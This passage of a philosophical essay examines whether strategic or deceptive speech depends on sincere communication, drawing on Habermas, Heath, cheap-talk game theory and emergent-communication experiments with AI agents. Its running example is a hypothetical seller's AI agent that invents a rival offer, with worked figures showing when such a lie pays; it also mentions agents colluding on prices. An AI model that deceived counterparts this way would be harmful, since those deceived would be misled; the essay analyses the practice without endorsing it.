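### A circle in the definitions

Austin uses "illocutionary" and "perlocutionary" to describe two aspects of the same utterance, whatever the speaker's motives. An honest warning is meant to have effects, and a lie is as much an assertion as a truthful report is. Habermas instead assigns illocutionary aims to communicative action and perlocutionary aims to strategic action. He then argues that perlocutionary effects depend on illocutionary success but not the other way round, and concludes that strategic speech depends on communicative speech. The conclusion follows only because he has already defined "illocutionary" to include reasoned agreement. According to the encyclopedia's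 entry, the argument virtually presupposes what it should explain.

Much less follows if the words keep Austin's meaning. The seller's agent must get the buyer's agent to understand that it is reporting an offer, but so must an honest agent. Both depend on the hearer understanding the sentence, which is no reason to think that the dishonest use depends on the honest one.

Steinhoff finds a similar shift within a single passage. Habermas observes that a strategic speaker fails if the hearer doesn't understand him, and infers that speech can influence people only if it is suited to illocutionary aims. But those aims include reasoned agreement, which Habermas elsewhere says strategic speech cannot produce. So by his own definitions, a successful lie never achieves the aim it supposedly depends on.

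Steinhoff also denies that a strategic speaker always needs to be understood, since shouting at people in a language they don't know may intimidate them even more. This is a fair counterexample to a claim about all strategic speech, but it has little bearing on lies, because a buyer's agent that couldn't understand the sentence about the other buyer would have no reason to bid more.

It is also unclear how much agreement the original mode of language involves. The lie about the offer of 70 imitates only the weak form of communicative action, because the buyer's agent has to accept a statement of fact but the two agents need not share an idea of a fair price. So even if the lie did depend on communicative speech, that would not show that it depended on agreement about what is right.

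### Honest talk as a means to an end

Habermas's argument also needs communicative and strategic action to be separate kinds of action. Baurmann (1985), in *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding*, doubts that they are. He describes four things that aiming at agreement could mean, using the example of a man who is thinking of building a house. The man may discuss house-building just because he enjoys the conversation. He may want to agree with his neighbour on whether building is advisable now. He may want the neighbour's agreement so that the neighbour will help him build. Or he may be willing to build only if the neighbour agrees.

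Baurmann thinks only the man who talks for pleasure falls outside means-ends reasoning, because he isn't using the conversation for anything. Such talk plays a marginal part in coordinating what people do. (Steinhoff would reject even this exception, since he counts an action done for its own sake as aimed at a goal.) The man who wants to settle whether building is advisable clearly has a goal. He looks for the arguments most likely to convince this particular neighbour, so he needs to know something about the neighbour's character and history. If the neighbour can't follow the arguments, the man gives up because they are ineffective, even though they are still valid.

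The man who wants help is a harder case, because he might get it faster by withholding information or by force. Baurmann argues that relying on persuasion can still be rational, and that calling it irrational confuses rationality with fixation on a single aim. Someone who builds a smaller house than he needs, for the sake of the environment, isn't reasoning badly about means, because his end is a house that does no ecological harm. Similarly, a man who refuses to treat his neighbour as a mere tool wants help within a relationship he values, and honest persuasion may be the best way to get it. The man who waits for his neighbour's agreement may also be reasoning about consequences, because he could lose the respect of the people around him if he went ahead without it.

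Baurmann concludes that whether someone seeks agreement depends on his aims and values, and that the structure of his reasoning doesn't settle it. He allows that a person who values agreement above everything else is a poor model of this kind of reasoning. His point also applies to trade. A firm that expects to deal with the same buyers next year can tell its agent to report only genuine offers, and the agent can then look for the most effective honest way to get a good price.

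Habermas would object that an agent which is honest only because honesty benefits it is honest with a reservation, and will stop being honest when the benefit disappears. That is true of some of Baurmann's cases, but not of the man who cares about his neighbour for the neighbour's own sake, even though he also reasons about means.

In his reply to Baurmann, Habermas argued that understanding differs from ordinary ends because it cannot be described separately from the means of reaching it. Describing the aim of getting a sentence understood requires mentioning the sentence, whereas a cook can describe the meal she wants without mentioning how she will cook it. Habermas also argued that a speaker cannot cause agreement as a cook causes a meal, because the hearer must agree freely.

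Steinhoff rejects both points. People rarely speak just to be understood. Someone who wants to keep a friend from taking a short cut through a field with a bull in it can give a reason, or can gently turn the friend's head towards the bull. Reasons also have effects on people, who can't choose which arguments convince them. Force can even secure the cooperation that argument requires. Steinhoff imagines a sceptic who refuses to argue until somebody holds him at gunpoint and orders him to weigh the arguments sincerely.

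The gun can make the sceptic consider an argument, but it cannot make the argument convince him, as Steinhoff's own view of belief implies. Similarly, a threat might make the buyer's agent look at a document without giving it any reason to think the document is genuine. Habermas can keep this contrast between force and reasons even if he gives up the idea that reasons aren't causes.

Steinhoff goes further than Baurmann and classes communicative action as a form of strategic action. As Habermas defines it, strategic action requires only that people pursue goals while taking account of what others will decide. Communicative action meets this requirement and adds further conditions, so it is a type of strategic action. Speakers' honesty with each other also doesn't make what they do moral. Two brothers who sincerely agree to murder their sleeping aunt, and direct each other with honest instructions,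 meet the definition of communicative action. So would two sellers' agents that were honest with each other while fixing a price at the buyers' expense.

Adrian Blau draws a milder conclusion from much the same evidence. He finds that communicative and means-ends rationality overlap, and suggests that sincerity and autonomy, rather than freedom from self-interest, distinguish the communicative kind. On this view, an agent can calculate how best to convince the buyer's agent and still act communicatively, as long as it is sincere and lets the buyer's agent judge for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Blau among those who consider the distinction useful even though Habermas's argument for it is inconclusive.

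Blau's version suits negotiating agents better than the original because they all have goals. The interesting question is then whether *deceptive* speech depends on sincere speech.

### What the liar exploits

Steinhoff denies this too. He argues that deception depends on the audience's belief that the speaker is addressing them honestly, not on actual honest speech, since none takes place when a speaker deceives an audience. An honest speaker relies on the same belief, because nobody would listen to her without it. So neither use of language has priority over the other.

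This is right about any single exchange, but it doesn't explain where the belief comes from. If the buyer's agent believes reports of rival offers because most of the ones it has received were true, then the lie depends indirectly on others' honest speech. But the belief could have other sources. The agent might be inexperienced, or its developers might have told it to take sellers at their word. It might also know that false reports carry a heavy fine and overestimate how often anyone enforces it.

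Steinhoff adds that an activity isn't more fundamental just because others depend on it. A heart surgeon cannot operate unless someone anaesthetises the patient, and may also need someone to mop her forehead, but this doesn't make forehead-mopping more fundamental than surgery. He then applies Habermas's test to speech aimed at understanding. Habermas grants that people who lack common ground often begin with hints, using indirect effects to get each other to grasp what they cannot yet say outright. In his terms, these hints are perlocutionary acts, and they serve the aim of understanding. If a use of language is parasitic whenever it makes use of another, then speech aimed at understanding is parasitic on these strategic acts.

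The reversal discredits the test but doesn't show that strategic speech is more basic. A speaker who drops a hint wants the hearer to see what she is doing, while a liar needs the hearer not to see it. Habermas's thesis was appealing only because of this difference, and counting both hints and lies as strategic obscures it.

Habermas also argues that strategic speakers rely on meanings that people first established by talking in order to understand one another. Steinhoff answers that, by Habermas's own account, children first learn demands as bare imperatives backed by sanctions. A mother who holds up a bottle and says "here's the bottle" is not asking her child to accept a claim to truth, a concept the child doesn't have. Even if everyone had to learn honest speech before lying, that order wouldn't make lying parasitic on honest speech, since everyone also had to eat before speaking, and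 speech isn't parasitic on eating.

The mother does, however, use the right word for the bottle. If she and everyone else named things at random, the child would never learn the word. So learning a language seems to require that people mostly use words truthfully, whether or not they make validity claims when they do so. This is a point about regular behaviour, and showing that a norm is involved takes a further argument.

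### Heath's defence of the distinction

Heath (2001) offers such an argument in *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*. He gives up Habermas's use of speech-act theory to explain social order, along with the troublesome use of Austin's terms. Instead, he recognises norm-governed action as a distinct type of rational action, in which someone does something because a norm calls for it, not simply because she expects a good result.

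Heath's main argument is that purely instrumental reasoning cannot account for communication, because reasoners with opposed interests would do best to "babble", according to Metapsychology's review of his book, *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*. Another review, *Can Strategic Reasoning Alone Account for the Formation of Social Norms?* (2010), reports that Heath thinks Habermas's criticism of instrumental reason does not go far enough. If Heath is right, Steinhoff cannot reduce all speech to the pursuit of ends, and strategic speakers presuppose something that strategy alone cannot supply.

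The presupposed norms may be quite modest. Suppose that speakers must follow norms to share a language, including a norm for what "70" means. A seller's agent that lies by saying "70" still follows that norm, because it wants the buyer's agent to think of seventy. Showing that speakers need norms of meaning therefore doesn't show that each of them must be sincere.

### Three meanings of "parasitic"

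Habermas's claim that strategic speech is parasitic on honest speech could mean that lying benefits the liar only where people trust most of what others tell them, that words have meaning only under a norm of sincerity, or that even liars are committed to that norm. These three claims need different kinds of support, and much of the dispute comes from treating an argument for one as an argument for another.

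The claim about trust concerns incentives. The observation that a lie must pass for an honest report supports it, and Steinhoff's point about belief qualifies this observation but does not refute it. Testing the claim would require studying markets and counting how often people believe what they hear, since analyzing what it means to assert something could not settle it.

The claim about meaning concerns what makes a language possible. Heath's argument and the example of the mother and the bottle both bear on it. Habermas himself supports it with his theory of meaning, which Steinhoff considers circular. To understand "Close the window!", a hearer must know whether it is a request or an order. On Habermas's theory, she learns this from the reasons that could back it up, but which reasons are relevant depends on which of the two it is.

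A defender could reply with Dummett's simpler idea that a sentence's meaning depends on what entitles someone to assert it. On this view, a liar breaks the rule that gives his sentence its meaning. This is probably the best argument from meaning to something like a norm of sincerity, though strictly it supports a rule that speakers must have grounds for what they say. It would also show only that a language community needs the rule, not what one speaker owes when he occasionally breaks it while most others keep it.

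Habermas and Apel need strategic speakers to be committed to sincerity themselves if every speaker is to presuppose the norms of argument. That commitment doesn't follow from the fact that strategic speech depends on trust. A liar can need other people to be sincere without accepting that he should be. Similarly, a cuckoo chick depends on reed warblers to feed it, but that doesn't commit cuckoos to feeding their own young.

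The dependence of strategic speech on sincere speech implies an obligation to be sincere only if we add a premise about fairness, such as that those who benefit from other people's restraint owe them the same restraint. Many people would accept this premise, but it is a moral principle, and a speaker who rejects it can still lie successfully and without contradicting himself.

The claim about commitment has better support in Habermas's idea that a speaker guarantees to back up what she asserts. Promises show why lying doesn't cancel this guarantee. Someone who promises to pay on Friday without intending to has still promised, and the other person may still demand the money. Likewise, a liar has still made an assertion, and the hearer may hold him to it.

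Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, distinguish sincere from insincere arguing by their felicity conditions, the conditions a speech act must meet to be performed properly, and hold that both are ways of arguing. This partly helps Habermas, because an insincere arguer cannot then say that the rules of argument never applied to him. But it also creates a difficulty, because if people can argue insincerely, an exchange can count as arguing without their sincerity. Habermas would have to require only that arguers *present themselves* as sincere, which liars also do.

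Relying on a norm is therefore different from being bound by it, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the seller's agent invents the offer of 70 and the buyer's agent doesn't believe it. The lie exploits nobody's trust, but the seller's agent has still made an assertion that the buyer's agent can ask it to support. Suppose instead that a human seller says nothing and leaves a rival dealer's business card where the buyer will see it. He exploits the buyer's trust in appearances without asserting anything, so no rule about sincere assertion applies to him. If he acted wrongly, he broke some other norm, such as one against misleading trading partners.

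### The invented offer

Even the claim about trust needs some correction in the case of the false "another buyer has offered 70". Suppose the goods are worth 100 to the buyer, and the seller would accept 62 if there were no rival. If the rival is real, the buyer's agent must bid 71 to win. Staying at 62 gains its principal 38 if there is no rival and nothing if there is one, while bidding 71 gains 29 either way. Raising the bid is therefore better on average if the chance that the rival exists exceeds 9 in 38, or about 24 per cent.

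If three in ten such reports were true, the buyer's agent should raise its bid after hearing one, and the lie would earn the seller 9. So the lie can be profitable even in a market where most such reports are false, as long as enough are true that ignoring them is too risky. It stops working only when the buyer's agent trusts such reports so little that it is better off ignoring them.

In this case, the dependence on meaning is still present but remote. The seller's agent can use the words "another buyer" because generations of people have used them to talk about actual buyers. If every seller's agent mentioned another buyer in every negotiation, buyers' agents would come to treat this as a conventional request to bid higher. The words would keep their ordinary meaning elsewhere, such as when the seller's agent reports real bids to its own principal.

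The buyer's agent is entitled to answer "Show me the offer" whether or not it believed the sentence. If the seller's agent is a speaker in the full sense, it has committed itself to the claim and must support it or withdraw it. But it can have this commitment without accepting any norm of sincerity. To plan the lie, it only needs to predict that the buyer's agent expects sincerity, which it can do without sharing that expectation. An agent whose training simply rewarded the sentence for raising bids may not even make that prediction.

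## Can self-interested agents share a language without a norm of sincerity?

Game theory is a good way to test Heath's (2001) claim that purely instrumental speakers with opposed interests would only babble. It studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its standard models give players goals and beliefs but no sense of obligation. If such players can still settle on a code and learn from each other's messages, agents can share a language without a norm of sincerity.

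### Lanterns in a belfry

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first game-theoretic account of language in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples is the signal that sent Paul Revere out to warn the countryside at the start of the American Revolution. A sexton watches the British troops from a church in Boston. He hangs no lantern in the belfry if they stay put, one if they set out by land, and two if they set out by sea. Depending on what he sees, Revere goes home, warns people of an attack by land, or warns them of an attack by sea.

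The two men want the same result, so neither gains by departing from the code while the other follows it. Game theorists call a combination of strategies with this property an equilibrium. Two lanterns for land and one for sea would have worked just as well. Three signals can stand for three situations in six ways, and all six let Revere do the right thing every time. Lewis calls each of them a signalling system. Roughly, a signalling system is a convention if people follow it because they expect each other to, and would have followed a different one if they had expected that instead.

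The sexton and Revere could agree on their code in words, but that doesn't explain how anyone got the first words. Lewis's answer is precedent. If a single lantern happened to accompany an attack by land last time, both men have some reason to expect the same again, and each repetition strengthens the expectation. According to Heath (1996), in *Is Language a Game?*, precedent also allows a newcomer to learn what a message means by watching others use it.

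The sexton has reason to signal truthfully even if he doesn't value honesty. If he hung two lanterns for an attack by land, Revere would send people to the wrong place, which the sexton doesn't want. When interests coincide, a shared history and self-interest are enough to produce both a code and its truthful use. But buyers' and sellers' interests coincide only in part.

### Talk between partial rivals

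In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much one person can tell another when their interests overlap only partly. They modeled cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that such messages can still affect what people earn, because people respond to them. A speaker who misinforms a listener causes the listener to make a mistake, which hurts the speaker too if their interests are close enough.

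Suppose a company's agent is about to order servers, and the supplier's agent knows how many the company will need. The need could be any number from 0 to 1,500, all equally likely. The company wants to order exactly what it needs, and its loss grows with the square of the error. The supplier wants the company to order 75 more than it needs, and the supplier's loss grows with the square of the distance from that target. It doesn't want a much larger order, perhaps because customers who badly overbuy cancel their contracts. Both agents know all of this, but only the supplier's agent knows the actual need.

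The company's agent cannot rely on an exact figure. If it believed the figures it was given, the supplier's agent would report a need of 600 as 675. If it subtracted 75 from every figure, the supplier's agent would add 150, and no correction would be large enough. Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer messages avoid this problem. For example, the two agents can use three words as follows.

| Message | Need it covers | Resulting order |
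|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 200 | 100 |
| "Medium" | 200 to 700 | 450 |
| "Large" | 700 to 1,500 | 1,100 |

The company's agent orders the midpoint of each range because that is its best guess. When the need is 300, the supplier's agent would like an order of 375. Saying "medium" gets it 450, which is 75 too many. The only exaggeration available, "large", would get it 1,100, which is much further from what it wants, so it truthfully says "medium".

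Each boundary between ranges has to fall where the supplier's agent is indifferent between the two neighbouring words. At a need of 200, the agent wants an order of 275, which is equally far from 100 and 450, the orders that the two words produce. More generally, if need is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the supplier's bias *b* is 75/1,500, or 1/20, in this example. If the range below a boundary has length *x* and the range above it has length *y*, the point halfway between the two resulting orders lies (*y* − *x*)/4 above the boundary. The supplier's target lies *b* above the boundary, and the two must be equal, so *y* = *x* + 4*b*. Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it.

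With *N* messages, the second range exceeds the first by 4*b*, the third exceeds it by 8*b*, and so on. These extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. They must leave some room on the scale for *N* copies of the first range, so *N* distinct messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* is 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the agents can use at most three. The boundaries between them fall at 2/15 and 7/15 of the scale. Once *b* reaches 1/4, or 375 servers, the agents can't use even two messages, and the company's agent does best to ignore the message it receives and order 750.

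Compared with no information, even three vague words cut the company's average squared error by about 81 per cent, and the supplier's average loss falls by the same amount. The supplier's agent achieves this without accepting any duty to be truthful, and the company's agent knows exactly how far to trust it. So Heath's claim about conflicting interests is too strong if it covers every conflict, because moderate conflict makes talk less precise and only severe conflict makes it uninformative.

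### "Another buyer has offered 70"

The seller's agent, which claims to have a rival buyer, is harder to believe than the supplier's agent. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. They imagine Sally, who is applying to a firm that has one hard job and one easy job. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in the hard job if it is low. Then she wants the firm to know the truth and can simply tell it. But if the hard job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her performance, she wants it to think her ability is high either way, so it learns nothing from what she says.

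A seller's agent is like Sally in the second case, because it gains if the buyer's agent believes there is a rival buyer, whether or not there is one. If nothing deters false reports, every seller's agent will claim to have a rival buyer, and the buyer's agent can only go by how common rivals are. On the figures used earlier, it should bid 71 if more than about 24 per cent of sellers have a rival buyer and stay at 62 if fewer do. In equilibrium the claim does not affect the bid, though it can still influence buyers who misjudge the market.

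Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in "Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining" (1989) that bargainers can nevertheless gain from cheap talk about other things. In their model, a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation first say whether they are keen to trade. If neither is keen, they go no further. Sounding keen makes negotiation more likely but weakens one's position on price.

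Some invented figures show why a buyer might be honest about how keen it is. Suppose a buyer's agent that sounds keen always gets to negotiate and pays 62 on average. One that sounds indifferent pays 55 on average, but gets to negotiate only if the seller is keen, which is true half the time. A buyer who values the goods at 100 gains an average of 38 by sounding keen and 22.5 by sounding indifferent. A buyer who values them at 65 gains an average of 3 by sounding keen and 5 by sounding indifferent. Each does best by telling the truth, even though both would like a lower price, because a buyer who values the goods more loses more if the talks never start.

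Agents also talk about what they intend to do. Farrell and Rabin add a second test for these messages, whether they are self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to carry out the plan if the listener believed it. They apply both tests to two competing producers, one of whom says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the two will meet many more times, and each threatens to return to full production once the other cheats, keeping the bargain can be in the speaker's interest, which would make the proposal self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because even a producer who means to cheat would like its competitor to cut output first.

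The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that messages of this kind should not be believed. Farrell and Rabin find his argument strong but suspect that such talk would help anyway, and they note that antitrust law and most experiments support their view. Sellers' agents might therefore collude through messages that strict theory treats as uninformative.

People also do better in bargaining than the theory allows. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a self-interested buyer and seller with private valuations must miss some deals that would benefit both, which limits the gains they can expect. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which bargainers who could talk exceeded that limit, and infer that some people told the truth despite an incentive to lie. If so, human sincerity yields gains that purely strategic agents would lose. Such agents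 would lose them because they lacked trust, even though they could still understand each other.

### Which word means what?

The agents could swap the words "small" and "large" in the table. If the supplier's agent said "large" for a need below 200, and the company's agent understood it that way, both would do exactly as well as before. "Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games" (Farrell, 1993) makes the general point that permuting the messages in any cheap-talk equilibrium produces another equilibrium. Sally could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. She could even say "my ability is low" when it is high, provided the firm understood her to mean that it was high.

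Streb and Torrens (2015), in *Meaningful Talk*, give the example of an advertisement for a used car. The seller has to give a phone number, and in theory there is an equilibrium for every way of scrambling the digits, as long as buyers know how to unscramble them. This is odd, because nobody reading the advertisement could know how. Similarly, Blume (2021), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, remarks that one wouldn't expect two players with a set of meaningless symbols and no history to communicate at all, even if their interests were identical.

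The existence of many possible codes isn't by itself a serious objection to Lewis. Different languages use different words for white, and their speakers can all describe a white house. Lewis also explains that people use one code rather than another because they have used it before. They learn from this precedent what to expect from one another, though the precedent isn't part of the payoffs.

The other gap is more awkward because, unlike a swap of words, it changes what people do. Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker therefore has no reason to choose one over another. Sally may then end up in the wrong job even though she and the firm both want the right one. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling from two people who share a language. They add that people usually start from the literal meaning of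 what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But this is an observation about people, and it doesn't follow from the definition of equilibrium.

### What Habermas's allies made of the gaps

James Johnson was among the first to see that these results might help Habermas. His 1993 article *Is Talk Really Cheap?* argues that critical theorists, as Habermas's followers call themselves, and rational choice theorists have parallel weaknesses and should learn from each other. He argues that game theory extends and deepens the critical theorists' basic intuition that strategic rationality alone cannot sustain social and political life. Babbling gives him some support. If players can ignore everything they hear and still be rational, then something more than rationality, as the models define it, must make people listen.

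Heath developed the point in a 1996 article, starting with a version of Lewis's game in which a builder shouts "block" or "slab" and an assistant passes him what he needs. Amadae (2018) recounts in *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics* that Heath later changed the incentives: the builder learns that he is paid by the hour, while the assistant is still paid by the job. The builder now has a reason to drag out the work, so he sometimes shouts "slab" when he needs a block. Heath concludes that this new incentive makes everything the builder says meaningless.

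That may exaggerate the damage, because in Crawford and Sobel's model agents can still convey some information when their interests partly conflict. But even when their interests conflict fully, as Heath noticed, a buyer who disbelieves the story about a rival offer still understands it. If a message's meaning were just the information it carries in equilibrium, a message that nobody believed would have no meaning.

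The words might keep their meaning without a norm. The builder and his assistant learned their two words while their interests coincided, and they could still remember them afterwards. Speakers carry one vocabulary from conversation to conversation, whereas Heath's example treats the change in incentives as if the language had to start again. Amadae doubts that there are enough situations of shared interest to maintain a language in this way. That is an empirical question, and the answer looks fairly favourable for negotiating agents. Even two agents that fight over every cent share an interest in understanding the delivery address, quantity and currency the same way.

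Heath's remaining argument concerns Farrell's attempt to rule out babbling. Farrell assumes that the players already share a rich language, so a listener can understand an unexpected statement but must decide whether to believe it. He counts the statement as credible if the speakers of whom it is true would gain by being believed, compared with the equilibrium they are in, and no other speakers would. He rejects any equilibrium that a credible statement would upset. Where interests coincide, this rules out babbling, because Sally can say "I have high ability" and the firm has good reason to believe her.

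Sometimes, though, every equilibrium fails. Blume gives an abstract example, retold here as a sale. A seller's goods are premium or ordinary, with equal probability. The buyer's agent can place a large order with penalties for defects, place a standard order, or send an inspector. If it knows nothing more, it places the standard order, which earns either kind of seller 1. The large order would earn a seller of premium goods 3, but a seller of ordinary goods would earn nothing because of the penalties. So the claim "these are premium goods" passes Farrell's test. But once the buyer's agent believes the claim, it infers that a seller who doesn't make it has ordinary goods. It sends an inspector, and the seller loses 1. Such a seller would rather make the claim too and earn nothing. When both kinds of seller make the claim, it is no longer believable, so the buyer's agent goes back to the standard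 order and the reasoning starts again.

Heath concludes from cases like this that instrumental reasoning cannot explain communication even among players who already share a language. In his view, people can mean things by their words only because they follow norms. Vesperoni (2010), in *Essay on "Is Language a Game?" by Joseph Heath*, notes that this reverses Habermas's order of explanation. Habermas thought people acquire commitments by using a meaningful language, whereas Heath thinks they can have a meaningful language because they can already commit themselves.

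The inference is premature, because the example of the premium goods shows only that one test of credibility doesn't always yield an answer, and game theorists can try others. Blume has proposed a procedure that always does. It starts with the literal meaning of each message, then works out each player's best reply to the other in turn until neither wants to change. In his game, both kinds of seller end up asking for the large order, and the buyer's agent places the standard one. Blume assumes a shared language from the start, so Heath can still ask where it came from, but Blume doesn't assume any promise to tell the truth.

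### Lewis, Searle and an umbrella

Amadae traces the dispute to two explanations of why people tell the truth. On Lewis's account, they do so when their interests align. He saw a difficulty when interests diverge, since someone may want everyone else to be truthful and still prefer to lie. He replied that the members of a language community are "habitually truthful" and expect the same of one another. Amadae objects that this assumes what Lewis had to explain. The objection is fair if Lewis meant to derive truthfulness from self-interest in every conversation. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a language needs no *norm* of truthfulness, because a habit is not an obligation. Agents might be habitually truthful only because of how someone trained them.

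John Searle begins instead with the commitments a speaker makes by speaking. He holds that believing something already commits a person to its truth, and that a speaker who states something commits herself to the world being as she says. This gives her a reason to be truthful that doesn't depend on what she wants. Lewis thought a theory that described the convention would also describe the speaker's intention to communicate. Searle separates the two, and holds that a speaker who sends a false signal merely to trigger a useful reaction isn't communicating in the full sense.

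Amadae, who finds Searle's view more coherent, illustrates the difference with two colleagues in a basement office. One knows that it is raining and wants the other's umbrella, so he is inclined to tell her that it is dry. If she reasons as a game theorist would, she considers what he stands to gain and discounts his report. If he deceives her anyway, she can punish him. According to Searle, Habermas and the philosopher Paul Grice, she can also tell him that he was wrong to deceive her, because he broke a rule that anyone who makes a statement accepts. Standard cheap-talk models cannot represent this complaint. Even a promise has no weight of its own in them, because saying "I promise" changes no payoffs.

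The complaint is a familiar part of human conversation, and a theory that leaves it out is incomplete. It shows that people hold one another to a norm of truthfulness. But it is weak evidence that they need the norm to understand each other, because the colleague understood the sentence about the weather before she thought about anyone's obligations.

### Literal meaning and the cost of lying

Game theorists have mostly dealt with the problem of permuted words by building ordinary language into their models. In Streb and Torrens's version, the listener first decodes the message, which is possible only if both players know the language. She then decides whether to trust its literal meaning or disregard it. This rules out the scrambled phone number and the reversed use of "high" and "low", but not babbling, since the listener may still distrust everything.

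Crawford suggests a different use of literal meaning. He imagines a speaker who tells the truth and a listener who responds as well as possible to such a speaker. A more sophisticated speaker exploits that listener, a more sophisticated listener allows for this, and so on. Real people seem to go only a few steps. In the laboratory experiments that Blume reviews, speakers exaggerate in the direction of their interests but are more truthful than equilibrium theory predicts, and listeners believe them more than they should. People therefore seem to start from honesty when they reason strategically. Habermas would welcome this finding, although a starting point in reasoning need not be a norm.

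A shared language can also make people less forthcoming. Farrell and Rabin imagine that Sally knows which of two tasks a firm ought to carry out, and that she would earn most if the firm hired her as a manager and let her choose. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the answer before she is hired, but only if the firm interprets everything she says, including "I won't tell you", as recommending one of the two tasks. In English she can refuse to answer and expect the firm to understand the refusal. Likewise, a seller's agent that can say "I will not discuss my limit" can avoid both revealing the limit and lying about it.

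Other economists assume that lying itself lowers the speaker's payoff. Streb and Torrens test this idea in a game where two people want to meet, either on the left or on the right. Both earn 1 if they meet and nothing otherwise, and the speaker loses a tiny amount if she names a place where she isn't. This rules out babbling. If the listener ignored her, she would tell the truth to avoid that loss, and the listener would then have a reason to pay attention. But the reversed code remains stable. A speaker on the left says "right", the listener correctly goes left, and she earns slightly less than 1. If she alone switched to the truth, the listener would go the wrong way and she would earn nothing.

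A disincentive to lie thus cannot create literal meaning, because nothing counts as a lie without a standard for what sentences already mean. Whether it amounts to a norm of sincerity depends on its source. If it is a fine, the speaker is as self-interested as before. If it is a distaste for lying, the modeller has given the speaker something very like the norm Heath was asking for. Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull chose a weak form of this distaste, in which players prefer honesty only when lying would not bring them more material gain.

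These replies concede a good deal to Heath about meaning but very little to Habermas about sincerity. None of them derives the literal meaning of words from the payoffs of a single game, so that meaning has to come from something besides each player's calculation in the game, such as a convention with a history. The players then have to know what "medium" or "another buyer" means to others, but they can still say either whenever it benefits them, whether or not it is true.

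### Agents that had to invent a language

Before AI agents could bargain in fluent English, researchers tested some of these ideas on small neural networks that began with no language. "Emergent Communication through Negotiation" (2018), by Kris Cao, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, reports the best-known attempt. Two agents had to divide a pool of items of three kinds. Each agent knew how much it valued each kind, but not how much the other did. They took turns for a limited number of rounds, and neither got anything if they failed to reach a deal. The agents learned by trial and error, with the value of the final deal as the reward.

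The agents could communicate in two ways. They could make concrete proposals, which took effect if the other agent accepted them. They could also send strings of symbols that had no initial meaning and no effect on the reward, so these were cheap talk in the strict sense. When each agent earned only the value of its own share, the pair learned to bargain with proposals but made no effective use of the symbols. When both earned the combined value of the two shares, they learned to use the symbols and reached better deals as a result.

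This looked like evidence that selfish agents cannot develop a language, as Heath might have expected. Michael Noukhovitch, Travis LaCroix and colleagues disputed that reading in "Emergent Communication under Competition" (2021). They designed a game much like Crawford and Sobel's, played on a circle. One agent sent a message about a target, the other chose a point, and each did better the closer that point was to its own ideal. The researchers could move the two ideal points apart in small steps, from complete agreement to complete conflict. When the points are on opposite sides of the circle, whatever one agent gains the other loses.

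Using standard learning methods, the agents learned to communicate even when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated in proportion to how much their interests overlapped. Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguished communication from manipulation, in which a message harms the listener by influencing it. They then revisited the 2018 negotiation game and found that a language emerged only if both agents could benefit from it. After a slight change to the rules, competing agents learned to communicate in that game too. The earlier failure therefore had more to do with the particular game than with selfishness itself.

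Both experiments fit the theory well. Nobody rewarded the agents for honesty, and their signals carried more information when their interests overlapped more. But the agents were very simple, and their messages concerned little more than a position or a preference. Neither game had anything like asking for a reason, so the results apply to signalling and provide little evidence about argument.

Agents built on language models start with a human language, so they no longer have to invent one, but they can still form new conventions. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in "Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations" (2025). They repeatedly paired agents from a larger group and rewarded both if they picked the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet the groups settled on a single name without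 central direction, much as Lewis's account predicts. Sometimes a group favoured one name even though its members had shown no such preference individually, and a small committed minority could get the rest to switch.

This is the most direct evidence so far that language-model agents can establish a convention through precedent alone. It covers only situations like the sexton's, in which both sides gain from matching and neither has a reason to lie. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent could presumably agree on a new word for a firm offer in the same way, but the seller's agent could then also use that word for an offer that wasn't firm.

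## Does bargaining require equal standing and freedom from threats?

A seller's agent can push up the price by saying truthfully what will happen if there is no deal and leaving the buyer's agent to decide how much it would pay to avoid that. This deceives nobody, so the argument that lies depend on honest speech doesn't apply. But it may still put pressure on the buyer's agent, which the rules of argument forbid.

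### Reasons and leverage

The social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes arguing, in which people try to change one another's minds by giving reasons, from bargaining, in which they try to change the terms of a deal by making promises and threats. He applied this distinction to the drafting of constitutions in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000). According to *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates*, he holds that arguments are judged by whether they are valid, and threats and promises by whether they are credible.

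Suppose the seller's agent says, "Goods like these sold for 65 last week." This is a reason to pay 65, and the buyer's agent can answer that those goods were newer. If the seller's agent says instead, "Pay 65 or I will sell to someone else," the age of the goods no longer matters. The buyer's agent has to judge whether another buyer exists and whether the seller would really sell to them.

Speakers can make a threat look like an argument by presenting it as a prediction. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. A few days later he explained that he had meant that foreign powers with claims on the country would find it in their own interest to side with the small states, not that the small states would seek them out. The other delegates could only believe or disbelieve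 the original threat, but they could dispute the claim about foreign powers with evidence, even though it gave them much the same reason to worry.

### Dividing 100

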